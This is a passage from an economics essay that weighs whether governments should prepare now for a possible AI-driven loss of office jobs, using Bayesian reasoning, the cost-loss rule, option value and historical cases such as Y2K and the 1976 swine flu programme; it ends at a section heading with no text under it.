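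If quiet data would instead appear only 20% of the time with an upheaval on the way, 40 of the 200 upheaval cases look quiet, and the estimated chance of an upheaval falls to 40 in 800, or 5%. Two people can start from the same 20% estimate, read the same jobs report and reach very different estimates because they disagree about how early signs of an upheaval should appear.

The data aren't entirely quiet either, since young workers in exposed jobs are falling behind. How much this should count depends on how easily something other than AI could have caused it:

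| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if an upheaval is coming | Chance of seeing it if not | Belief afterwards, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet totals, if signals show late | 70% | 95% | 16% |
| Quiet totals, if signals show early | 20% | 95% | 5% |
| Quiet totals plus a gap among the young, with few other likely causes | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| Quiet totals plus a gap among the young, which a slump could also cause | 60% | 50% | 23% |

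All the percentages are invented, but the last row seems closer to the truth than the third, because much of the Stanford gap disappears after adjusting for education and much of the hiring slump is unrelated to Copilot. Someone who accepts the last row would end 2026 believing roughly what they believed before.

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that earlier technologies appeared in economic data years or decades after their arrival, because businesses had to reorganise before they could benefit. The absence of visible job loss so far therefore shows little about AI's eventual effect. But slow reorganisation would also delay any upheaval, so it is a poor defence of a five-year forecast. Losing 10 million entry-level jobs by May 2030, roughly equivalent to Amodei's figure, would mean losing about 240,000 a month from now on.

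A forecaster who wants to keep the 70% therefore needs a reason to expect little change at first and a great deal soon afterwards. One possibility is that a firm still needs a clerk while AI does only part of her work, but may stop needing her quite suddenly when AI can do the rest. Another is that the losses will come in a recession. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that American losses of routine jobs since the 1980s came overwhelmingly in downturns, when firms were cutting staff anyway. If that holds for AI, several years of growth without visible job losses would be little guide to what will happen in the next recession.

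How much the absence of visible job loss shows also depends on how many firms already use AI, and survey estimates differ widely. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), another Census Bureau working paper, puts the share at 18% of American firms, or 32% when weighted by employment, from November 2025 to January 2026. For the same months, NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* puts it at roughly 70% across the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The surveys probably define use differently. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, most of the effect on jobs could still be to come. If 70% of firms use AI seriously and total employment has barely changed, the absence of visible job loss is stronger evidence against a coming upheaval.

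Quiet jobs data are good evidence against an upheaval in the next year but almost no evidence against a later one. Suppose the 20% chance of an upheaval is spread evenly over five years, at four percentage points a year. Suppose also that the data would look quiet only a fifth of the time if an upheaval were due within twelve months, but 95% of the time if it were due later or not coming at all. Seeing quiet data then lowers the chance of an upheaval in the first year from 4% to under 1%, and raises the chance of a later one from 16% to 16.5%.

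### The record of earlier forecasts

The 20% also has to come from somewhere, and people usually appeal to past forecasts, most of which were too gloomy.

Unemployment in the United States reached 7% in 1961, and many people blamed automation. In 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling warned President Johnson that computers and automatic machines would break the link between jobs and income. Congress created a national commission on technology and automation. By the time it reported in February 1966, unemployment had dropped below 4%. The commission blamed the earlier joblessness mainly on weak demand and concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It still recommended an income floor for poor families and public jobs for people the economy left behind.

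In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged 70 occupations by hand, and an algorithm extended the judgements to 702. About 144 million Americans had jobs that year, and almost 164 million do now. Frey and Osborne had estimated which jobs machines might technically be able to do, and explicitly did not forecast how many would disappear, but people repeated the 47% without that qualification. Their two decades end in 2033, so the estimate hasn't strictly been disproved.

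Hinton's forecast about radiologists is the most instructive of the failures, because he was largely right about what AI could do. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, since AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Those ten years have passed, and Brookings says that AI can already outperform doctors in radiology. But besides reading scans, radiologists carry out procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility when something goes wrong.

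Economists made the opposite mistake about Chinese imports. In the 1990s most expected trade with poorer countries to do modest harm to American workers, who would move to other jobs or towns. Manufacturing employment then fell from about 17 million in 2000 to under 12 million in 2010. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found higher unemployment and lower wages in areas whose industries competed more with Chinese goods, and attributed about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007 to the imports. Many displaced workers never moved or found equivalent work.

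National unemployment was 4.6% in 2007, after years of growing import competition from China, so an observer watching only the headline rate would have seen nothing wrong. Autor and his colleagues published their paper on the resulting local job losses in 2013, twelve years after China joined the World Trade Organization. That delay is a problem for anyone who expects to notice harm in time to react.

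The pessimists wrongly assumed that a job disappears once a machine can do its main task. In the import case, the economists were wrong to expect the workers directly affected to adjust just because workers adjust on average. Today's national figures are also averages, so the import case is a reason to give the payroll studies more weight than the unemployment rate.

### Who is forecasting

Amodei has an obvious commercial interest in dramatic claims about AI, but the people who dismiss the danger have interests too. Fairlie and Wu quote Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, calling talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls AI a scapegoat for downsizing, and says that until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. Huang and Amodei both profit from AI and still disagree, so selling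 AI doesn't determine what a person forecasts. Their interests are a reason to ignore how confident they are, but don't show which of them is wrong.

Employers' statements deserve even less weight. Brookings points out that a chief executive would rather attribute a hiring freeze to AI than admit to overhiring after the pandemic. The same review warns of a "narrator's bias" because the economists and journalists who write about AI can easily imagine it doing their own work, which was less true of factory robots.

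In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Jason Furman (2026), who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that AI directed by senior people could do 95% of what he did as a junior staffer at the Council in the 1990s. He thinks about ten people with AI could reproduce most of what his staff of 35 produced. But he also thinks that junior staff at the National Economic Council, the White House's other group of economic advisers, are probably safer, because they spend their time running meetings and building coalitions. The two offices hire similar people, and it would be hard to tell them apart using AI exposure scores.

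### Which past case resembles this one

Project Syndicate's *The Jobless AI Future Is Still a Long Way Off* (2023) argued that the odds of an AI jobs apocalypse over the next several decades were "vanishingly small", because five decades of computers and robots had cut the share of factory and clerical jobs without any upward trend in unemployment. This is a fair reading of the record for whole economies, where technology has never caused lasting mass unemployment. But many groups of workers, from hand-weavers to those in factory towns, have lost their livelihoods within a few years. The upheaval in question, a fast and large loss of jobs in one broad class of work, falls somewhere between these two kinds of case, and neither record shows how likely it is.

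People also look to history for how quickly technology replaces workers. In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, the economist Raghuram Rajan notes that automatic telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, yet the last human operator in the United States kept her job until the 1980s. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made this argument more generally in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November 2026. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to set the pace of its effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

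On the same day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI development. They see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one laboratory.

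The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the AI Futures Project is forecasting what AI will be able to do, and Kapoor and his colleagues are talking about what happens next. Both could be right, in which case the upheaval would arrive years after the technology that makes it possible. They disagree about whether much better AI would itself remove the obstacles. A firm has to redesign its work around a tool that helps an accountant, but a system that can do everything an accountant does might need little more than an account and a list of clients. Radiology is evidence for the sceptics, since better machines didn't remove the legal responsibility. Programming is evidence for the other side, because 62% of the firms in Raymond and Dillon's sample had adopted Copilot within two and a half years of its launch, generally for most of their technical staff.

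Workers can lose their jobs to competition even if their own employers adopt no new technology. The Bell System had a near-monopoly, so it could replace its telephone operators at its own pace. American furniture workers, by contrast, lost their jobs because customers switched to imports. If new firms built around AI can offer legal or accounting work at a fraction of the price, slow adoption by existing firms won't protect their workers. Tawil lists this kind of competition among the reasons people alarmed about AI expect rapid layoffs. Rajan doubts it, because customers want assurance of reliable service and established firms are better placed to give it.

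An early sign of upheaval would be small new firms taking work from large old ones, but the best current studies are poorly suited to detecting this. Raymond and Dillon's sample consists of large firms that were GitHub customers before 2023. The main Stanford sample includes only firms that survived the whole period. The Stanford results hold up when firms can enter and leave the sample, but Brynjolfsson and his co-authors caution that ADP's clients may not fully represent new businesses.

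## What makes a precaution wasteful

We can't tell from stable job figures whether the upheaval is coming, so anyone who prepares now may be preparing for something that never happens. Critics of early action call that waste, but people use the word for three different complaints, one of which isn't about the decision to prepare.

Suppose a family buys a fire extinguisher. If they never have a fire, it was unneeded. If they paid $5,000 for a model that costs $40 elsewhere, it was overpriced, whether or not they have a fire. If the canister was empty, it was useless, but they may not find out until they need it.

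The family could have avoided overpaying by checking other shops, and avoided buying an empty extinguisher by looking at the gauge. But nobody could have told them on the day of purchase that their house would never burn. Taking a precaution that turns out to be unneeded may therefore have been a good decision, unlike taking one that is overpriced or useless.

### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters and economists use the cost-loss rule to decide whether a precaution is worth taking. Under this rule, a precaution is worth taking when its cost (C) is less than the probability of the harm (p) times the loss the precaution would avert (L), or C < p × L.

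A fruit grower can spend $2,000 running heaters on a cold night to protect a crop worth $50,000. The break-even probability is 2 ÷ 50 = 4%, so the grower should run the heaters whenever the chance of a killing frost is higher than that. If the chance is 10% on each of 100 nights, heating every night costs $200,000 and saves about ten crops, worth $500,000, even though the heaters aren't needed on about 90 nights. When the chance is just above 4%, the grower is still right to run the heaters, even though they aren't needed on nearly 96 nights in 100.

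A run of unused precautions is weak evidence that taking them was a mistake. If the chance of frost is 4% a night, precautions taken on 20 nights in a row will all go unused about 44% of the time.

L is the loss that the precaution would prevent, which is usually smaller than the whole loss. If the heaters save only half the crop, L falls to $25,000 and the break-even probability doubles to 8%. If they don't work, L is zero and they aren't justified however likely frost is. Side benefits also matter, because they reduce the real cost.

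Each addition to a precaution also has to pass the test separately. If a second set of heaters costs another $2,000 a night and saves only another $10,000 of fruit, it is worth running only when the chance of frost is above 20%. At 10%, running both sets is still worthwhile overall, since they cost $4,000 and save an expected $6,000. But the second set costs $2,000 and saves an expected $1,000, so running it wastes $1,000 a night. Much of the waste in real precautions is probably of this kind.

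The rule assumes that gains and losses average out over many decisions. A grower who would go bankrupt after losing one crop can reasonably pay more than the rule allows, just as homeowners pay more for insurance than their expected loss.

### Judging by results

After the event, people tend to judge a decision by what happened and forget how likely it was. In a 1988 study by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, people rated the same decision, such as a surgeon's choice to operate, as worse when it turned out badly, even though it was based on the same information. Someone who judges precautions this way will call every unneeded one a waste.

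Successful precautions make the danger look, in hindsight, as if it had never been serious. This is called the preparedness paradox. A town that builds a levee and stays dry for thirty years may wonder why it paid for the levee, and may even build houses on the flood plain.

A quiet outcome doesn't prove that a precaution was wasted, because we would expect the same outcome if the precaution had worked. But we would also expect it if there had been no danger, so anyone who oversold a danger can use the same argument as an excuse. To tell the two cases apart, we need to find people who faced the same predicted danger and didn't prepare.

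The paradox would affect some responses to AI more than others. If Congress slowed the adoption of AI and office employment held up, it would be very hard to know whether the law had saved any jobs. Better unemployment insurance wouldn't have this problem, because it doesn't prevent layoffs. If the upheaval came, the layoffs would be visible and people could check whether the payments arrived.

### Y2K: a real bug and an excessive bill

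Many twentieth-century programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. By the late 1990s, people feared that this "Y2K bug" would shut down banks, power stations and air traffic control. Firms and governments spent as much as US$500 billion worldwide on finding and fixing it, including an estimated A$12 billion in Australia, according to *The Y2K Scare* (Quiggin, 2005). Quiggin suspects that the Australian figure is too high, because the federal government was unusually thorough but allocated only A$530 million to fixing its own systems. When the date changed in Australia and New Zealand, the most serious failure reported was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date.

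The people who had run the Y2K repair programmes said the lack of serious failures proved that the repairs had worked. Quiggin looked at places that had done much less. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country worked only on critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe ignored the problem. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw most of their embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Little went wrong in any of these places, and small businesses and schools that had not prepared also had few problems.

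The American council in charge of the effort explained that small firms tend not to report problems they can fix quickly. More than 70% of companies had experienced Y2K glitches before the date change, and the public had noticed almost none of them. Quiggin responds that these firms had successfully followed a policy of "fix on failure", and that large organisations could have done the same with most of their systems.

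Repairing systems after they fail can be much cheaper than checking them in advance. Suppose a firm has 50 computer systems, five of which it can't operate without. Checking a system in advance costs $20,000. If one of the vital five fails, the firm loses $1 million, so checking it makes sense if its chance of failure is above 2%. If one of the other 45 fails, a programmer can repair it for $5,000, because the failure shows where the faulty code is. Checking those 45 in advance would waste money even if every one were certain to fail. Checking only the vital five and repairing the others as they fail would cost between $100,000 and $325,000, depending on how many fail, while checking all 50 would cost $1 million.

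Quiggin was publishing his doubts in the Australian press by September 1999, so he isn't judging only by hindsight. Many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year by then, so date errors should already have been appearing. The consultants Gartner Group had estimated that 35% of failures would come in 1999, which implies almost two in 2000 for every one in 1999. Since nobody had reported a failure in a critical system, Quiggin argues that the best forecast for 2000 was also zero. That is slightly too strong. If the expected number for 1999 had been three, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none, so the data were compatible with five or six critical failures in 2000, though not with hundreds. Many organisations had also repaired their most important systems by 1999, so his argument is better evidence that firms should have spent less that year than that the earlier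 repairs were pointless.

Defenders of the spending also argue that the countries that did little were less computerised, and that these countries benefited from work Americans had already done. Quiggin calls the first claim absurd for Italy, and adds that countries relying on older machines should have had more trouble, not less. He answers the second by saying that, if so, Australia could have waited too. This seems right for Australia, but not every country could have waited, because somebody has to write the repairs before others can copy them.

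Italy did repair some critical systems, so the comparison with it is evidence that repairing everything was overpriced, but not that repairing nothing would have been safe. Some of the money also bought useful things. The Australian Treasury thought at the time that the new technology could raise productivity, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

Quiggin blames the overspending on managers' lopsided incentives. Anyone who recommended fixing systems only when they failed would get little credit for the savings and a lot of blame, or a lawsuit, if something important broke. It was safer to recommend fixing everything, because if nothing broke in January, the work would look like a success. He thinks this is partly why the panic was worst in English-speaking countries, where people sue more readily. Governments also had no reason to check afterwards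 whether the spending was justified. Australia published a 17-page report that didn't try to compare costs and benefits. Looking back 25 years later in *Y2K*, Quiggin finds that hardly anybody has changed their mind.

The incentive to take precautions just to avoid blame applies only partly to AI and jobs. A company's directors might buy an expensive "AI readiness" programme for this reason, but courts won't hold senators liable for unemployment.

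### Swine flu: two decisions in one

In early 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu that normally infects pigs. About a dozen others had fallen ill with it, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 had caught it. Scientists thought that a related virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and that almost nobody under 50 would have any immunity.

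A committee of experts met on 10 March to advise the government's Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20% but didn't tell one another, according to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study commissioned by a later health secretary. David Sencer, the head of the CDC, then wrote a memo calling a pandemic a "strong possibility". Five days after the meeting, though nobody had found any new cases since, the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the 1918 virus would return and projected a million American deaths.

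Congress provided $135 million to vaccinate the whole population against a pandemic that never came. Vaccination began on 1 October and stopped on 16 December, after doctors noticed that some recipients were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. By then more than 40 million people had been vaccinated. Investigators eventually counted 362 cases within six weeks of vaccination, almost nine times the normal rate. That is about 320 more than expected, or one extra case for every 140,000 people vaccinated.

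The vaccine was unneeded, but the cost-loss rule suggests that making it was a good bet. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans, a tenth of the 1918 toll, and vaccination would have saved half of them. Even at a 2% chance, the programme would have saved 500 lives on average, at $270,000 each. At 20% it would have saved 5,000, at $27,000 each. Few governments would call that extravagant. (The estimate leaves out what the states spent, and the side effect, which nobody had foreseen.)

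One of Neustadt and Fineberg's main criticisms of the government is its "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided". They don't criticise it for preparing. The swine flu vaccine was grown in hens' eggs, and manufacturers needed an order within about two weeks to have enough of them. The decision whether to inject anybody had no such deadline. Sencer's memo combined the two decisions, so the deadline for buying eggs became the deadline for committing to vaccinate 213 million people.

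One committee member, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would lead them to stop and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already rejected stockpiling because immunity takes two weeks to develop, flu makes people ill within days, and air travel could spread it across the country. Another official worried about how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. At the White House, Paul O'Neill of the budget office saw no reason to make the president decide twice.

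The concern about air travel was reasonable, since some people would have caught the flu while waiting for their injections. But how much protection a delay would lose depended on how likely a pandemic still was, and by October that likelihood had fallen a long way because there had been no further sign of swine flu. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer could have had the vaccine made but waited for a second outbreak before starting mass vaccination. Waiting would have spared most of the people who were paralysed.

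The programme might have failed even if the pandemic had come. Six months after President Ford announced it, states that doubted the danger still weren't ready to vaccinate. Some of the sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak. That seems optimistic, because they hadn't written a plan, and two months is a long time when a disease spreads in weeks. The programme did leave the country with a much better system for monitoring disease, which also helped doctors detect the side effect.

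### Plans that only reassure

Some precautions would fail no matter when the danger came, and the people relying on them may not know it. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents". Organisations write them for disasters they have little or no experience of, and use them to persuade the public, regulators and sometimes themselves that everything is under control. They often do this by treating the unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of something familiar. American civil defence planners, for example, treated evacuating cities before a nuclear war as a big traffic problem.

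Clarke also discusses the plans for oil spills in Alaska. The pipeline company promised in its plan to have equipment at a spill in Prince William Sound within about five hours. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil, the equipment took more than twelve hours to arrive. Crews recovered only a small part of the oil.

A fantasy document costs little, so it rarely appears on lists of government waste. But it averts almost no loss, and it can do harm if people stop asking for something better. Written plans for the upheaval could easily become fantasy documents. Suppose a government drafts a bill that promises emergency income to 10 million laid-off workers within a month, but its benefit offices can process only 500,000 new claims a week. The last workers would wait 20 weeks. The bill might cost $2 million to write, and most of the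 workers would still be paid late unless the benefit offices improved.

Clarke's argument doesn't count against all planning, because writing a plan can reveal what is missing if somebody tries to find out. Neustadt and Fineberg quote a health official who thought the swine flu programme had needed a day around a table, working through everything that could go wrong. They also suggest planning backwards from the last step, asking what has to be in place before each one. In the example above, an official would work back from "the money arrives" to "somebody processes the claim" and easily spot the 20-week queue.

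### What floods and storms show

Unlike Y2K and swine flu, natural disasters happen often enough for researchers to estimate what preparation is worth on average. Healy and Malhotra (2009) did this for American counties in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparing for disasters, for example through flood control, and $3.05 billion a year on relief after them.

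The study compared each county with itself over time and found that 1% more spending on preparedness was followed by about 0.105% less damage over the next four-year election cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so that reduction is worth $49.4 million. Preparedness spending had averaged $670 million over the two previous cycles, so 1% of it is $6.7 million, which works out to $7.37 of damage avoided for every extra dollar. Since a levee outlasts one cycle, the study also counted benefits in later cycles, with each cycle of delay reducing a benefit to about 68% of its value to allow for interest and wear. The $7.37 arrives after one cycle, so it counts as about $5 today, and adding the later cycles brings the total to roughly $15.

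The margin of error on the 0.105% implies a range of about $1.60 to $13 for the first cycle, though even the low end is more than a dollar. This is also an average return, and Healy and Malhotra point out that governments probably do the most urgent projects first, so the next project would return less. When they looked separately at preparedness that improves disaster response, such as training and contingency planning, they found no clear effect on damage. That may be because they measured damage to property and crops, which doesn't count the lives saved by a good evacuation.

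Healy and Malhotra found that when federal disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote. They conclude that voters encourage governments to prepare too little.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute this account of voters. Large majorities in their two national surveys wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and respondents were more likely to back candidates who favoured it. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters rarely hear about prevention, whereas relief follows an event that is already in the news. Voters could therefore favour prevention in surveys but not reward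 it at elections. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* adds that legislators misjudge what the public wants.

Governments prepare too much for some risks and too little for others, apparently depending on what people can see. The Y2K bug was widely known and managers feared blame, so they overspent. Few people notice flood defences until they fail. Healy and Malhotra give airport security after the September 2001 attacks as a possible example of overspending on visible precautions. For AI, this pattern would favour well-publicised retraining schemes over new computers for unemployment offices, regardless of which would help more.

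### From recurring disasters to a new one

Applying the $15 figure to AI would be a mistake. Healy and Malhotra could calculate it because almost every county has a damaging storm, flood or fire every few years, and engineers know that levees hold back water. No country has had an AI upheaval, and nobody knows how well retraining would work in one. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that forecasters of advanced AI have no forecasts with known outcomes to check their accuracy against. They recommend that governments plan anyway, as defence planners do for wars whose probability they can't agree on.

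That is sensible advice about whether to plan, but it doesn't help us decide how much to spend. The cost-loss rule can still help, even without an estimate of the upheaval's probability. We can use it to calculate the break-even probability of each precaution, then ask who believes the upheaval is more likely than that.

The two analysts from earlier both think an upheaval would cost $1 trillion, but one gives it a 2% chance and the other 40%. Suppose better labour statistics cost $50 million and would help the government reduce the loss by 0.5%, or $5 billion. The break-even probability is 1%, so both analysts should buy the statistics without having to settle their disagreement first. Suppose new unemployment insurance systems cost $2.5 billion and would reduce the loss by 2.5%, or $25 billion. The break-even probability is then 10%, so the second analyst should buy the systems and the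 first should not.

The sceptical analyst might still have a reason to agree. A 2% chance of saving $25 billion is worth $500 million, which leaves $2 billion of the cost to justify. Better systems would also help in ordinary recessions, and the old ones lost billions in the pandemic. If new systems would save $2 billion in recessions over the next couple of decades, they are worth buying even for somebody who thinks the upheaval almost certainly won't happen. Economists can estimate those savings from past recessions, but they have no similar record for estimating the probability of the upheaval.

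## The value of waiting and what it costs

The cost-loss rule treats a precaution as something to buy now or never. In practice, a government can often buy the same precaution next year, when it will know more. That can be a good reason to wait, even if buying today would pay off on average.

Suppose a state could build a $100 million college that trains people for office jobs. It would bring $10 million in benefits in its first year. After that, it would bring $20 million a year if employers still wanted the skills it taught, or $4 million a year if AI had taken over the work. The two outcomes are equally likely, and by next year everyone will know which one has happened.

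At an interest rate of 10%, $20 million a year from next year on is worth $200 million today, and $4 million a year is worth $40 million. If the state builds now, it gains 10 + 200 − 100 = $110 million in the good case and loses $50 million in the bad one. The average gain is $30 million, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits favours building.

If the state waits a year, it builds only in the good case, where it gains $120 million a year from now, worth about $109 million today. In the bad case it loses nothing, so the average gain is about $55 million. Compared with building now, waiting costs the state roughly $1 million if the news is good and saves it $50 million if the news is bad. On average, waiting is worth about $25 million more. This difference is the option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more.

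Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied this reasoning to wild land, which a developer can build on later but nobody can restore. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Two decades later, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made it for factories and other investments that a firm can't get its money back from. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two versions are mathematically the same. Both depend on this inequality, in which A and B are the payoffs from two choices and E is the average over possible outcomes:

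E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B])

People who choose after learning the outcome do at least as well on average as people who have to choose beforehand. In next year's money, a state that decides about the college after the news gains $120 million half the time and nothing the other half, an average of $60 million. A state that has to decide before the news gains an average of $32 million. The argument doesn't assume that the state is averse to risk.

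Waiting has value only if the state learns something during the year. If it learned nothing, waiting would only postpone the same gamble, and the $32 million would be worth about $29 million today, slightly less than the value of building at once. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher's argument also depends on the information arriving whether or not anyone acts. If the state could find out what employers want only by training some people, it would learn nothing by waiting.

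Arrow and Fisher's result also covers all-or-nothing choices, but economists have disagreed about whether it holds when a government chooses how much to spend. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it usually does and that the real exceptions are special cases. If they are right, the more a government expects to learn, the less it should commit now to things it can't undo.

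### Harm that nobody can undo

In the college example, the only thing the state can't undo is its spending. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) looks at cases where the harm is irreversible too. A government has a reason to delay requiring power companies to install equipment that cleans their exhaust, because the companies can't recover the money they spend on it. But it also has a reason to act early, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both effects, so it can recommend a policy too soon or too late.

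Pindyck uses a simple model to calculate how much sunk costs should delay a policy. The policy ends emissions permanently, nobody can recover its cost, and the damage from pollution drifts up and down unpredictably. He finds that the government should wait until the damage reaches γ ÷ (γ − 1) times the level at which ordinary analysis would favour acting, where γ falls as uncertainty rises. If the interest rate is 4% and the damage has no trend but varies by about 20% a year, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the damage is twice that level. If the damage varies by 40% a year, the government should wait until it is nearly four times that level.

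Multipliers that large are a serious argument for waiting on expensive policies. But in this model pollution builds up steadily and the damage never jumps, so a government that waits always sees trouble coming and loses little by waiting another year. A government facing a sudden loss of 10 million jobs would have neither advantage.

Job losses can do lasting damage too. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left struggling firms in the early 1980s and found that, some five years later, they still earned about a quarter less than expected. For someone who would have earned $60,000, that is $15,000 a year, and the loss looks close to permanent. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadians who left college in a recession earned about 9% less at first and took around ten years to catch up. Whole local economies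 can also fail to recover, as happened in the American towns that lost factories to Chinese imports.

Lost skills can also be slow to rebuild. Suppose accounting firms hire no juniors from 2027 to 2029, because AI does the junior work, and then find that they still need experienced people to check it. In 2034 nobody would have between five and seven years' experience, and firms could not train anyone to that level in less than five years, whatever they spent. The firms that hired fewer junior programmers after buying Copilot may be taking the same risk on a small scale.

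Acting early and waiting can both cause irreversible losses. A government can't recover $170 billion spent on investment accounts, and a 50-year-old can't recover a lost career. Whether to wait depends on how large the two losses are and how much of the harm would happen before a response could work.

### Waiting, preparing and committing

Suppose a government has three choices, with these total costs in billions of dollars:

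| Choice | Cost if the upheaval comes | Cost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, and improvise if harm appears | 400 | 0 |
| Prepare cheaply, and act on a signal | 160 | 10 |
| Commit fully now | 100 | 100 |

The numbers are invented. The $160 billion consists of $10 billion for preparation, $100 billion for the full response, and $50 billion of harm done before the response takes effect. The table also assumes that the signal is reliable, which is optimistic.

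If p is the probability of an upheaval, waiting costs 400p on average, preparing costs 160p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 150p, and committing costs 100. Waiting is cheapest when p is below 4%, preparing is cheapest from 4% to 60%, and committing is cheapest above 60%.

At a 30% chance, committing now costs $100 billion and waiting costs an average of $120 billion, so committing passes the cost-loss rule. But preparing costs only $55 billion on average, because the government pays for the full response only if it turns out to need it. Someone who considered only waiting and committing would switch from waiting to committing at 25% and miss that preparing is the cheapest choice on either side of that point.

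An analyst who gives the upheaval a 40% chance should prepare. At a 2% chance, waiting costs an average of $8 billion and preparing costs $13 billion, so the analyst should wait unless savings in ordinary recessions make up the $5 billion difference.

Now suppose the upheaval would come slowly, with firms shedding jobs over fifteen years. A government that starts from nothing when the first losses appear would still have time to build what it needs. Waiting then costs $160 billion if the upheaval comes, the same as preparing, and nothing if it doesn't. Preparing is therefore never cheaper than waiting, and waiting is cheaper than committing as long as 160p is less than 100, which is true up to 62.5%. The slower speed alone raises the probability below which waiting is cheapest from 4% to 62.5%.

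Between these extremes, preparing is worthwhile if the chance of an upheaval is above 10% and it would cost an unprepared government $250 billion, or if the chance is above 20% and it would cost $200 billion. Nobody knows how fast an upheaval would be either. If there were a one in four chance of a fast one, an upheaval would cost an unprepared government an average of 0.25 × $400 billion + 0.75 × $160 billion = $220 billion. Preparing would then be cheaper than waiting if the chance of an upheaval were above about 14%.

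This may explain part of the disagreement over the July statement. The monks and farmers in Cochrane's examples had decades to adjust, while Korinek expects people to have only a few years, so each gives sensible advice for the speed of change he assumes.

### Lead time

Lead time is how long a response takes to work once somebody has decided on it. Noticing the harm and making the decision take time too. If statisticians need six months to see a loss of jobs clearly, Congress needs two months to pass a law, and state agencies need four months to carry it out, help arrives a year after the losses begin. By then, half of the harm has happened if it builds evenly over two years, but only a tenth if it builds evenly over ten.

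Different preparations shorten different parts of that year. Better data help people notice sooner, written plans and conditional rules speed up the decision, and standing capacity shortens the lead time. A government that shortens only one part may gain little. For example, a modern payment system doesn't help much if Congress spends a year debating whether AI caused the layoffs.

Noticing the upheaval could easily be the slowest step. Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *The Iceberg Index*, warn that by the time AI's effects show up in official statistics, governments may be spending billions to teach skills that AI has already displaced. To look further ahead, they modelled 151 million American workers and estimated which of their skills AI tools can already perform. These skills account for 11.7% of wages, compared with 2.2% for the computing and technology jobs where adoption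 is most visible. But the index covers only what AI tools could do, and Chopra and colleagues compare it to a map of earthquake zones, which shows where earthquakes are likely but not when. A government could use the index to choose which jobs to monitor, but it would still have to monitor them to find out when AI was affecting them.

Waiting is worthwhile when people will learn something useful in the meantime, when they will learn it before most of the harm is done, and when they will still be able to respond afterwards. Waiting to tax AI tools that replace workers meets these conditions fairly well unless the upheaval is very fast. In another year or two, people will know more about which tools replace workers, and Congress could pass the tax then.

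The argument for waiting is weak when it comes to improving how states pay benefits. Another year of employment data wouldn't help a state learn whether its payment systems work, and a state can't build a new system in the middle of a fast upheaval. The argument is weakest for measurement, which produces the information that waiting is supposed to provide. If nobody asks firms in 2026 how many junior vacancies they have cancelled, nobody can reliably find out in 2029.

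### Paying a little to learn

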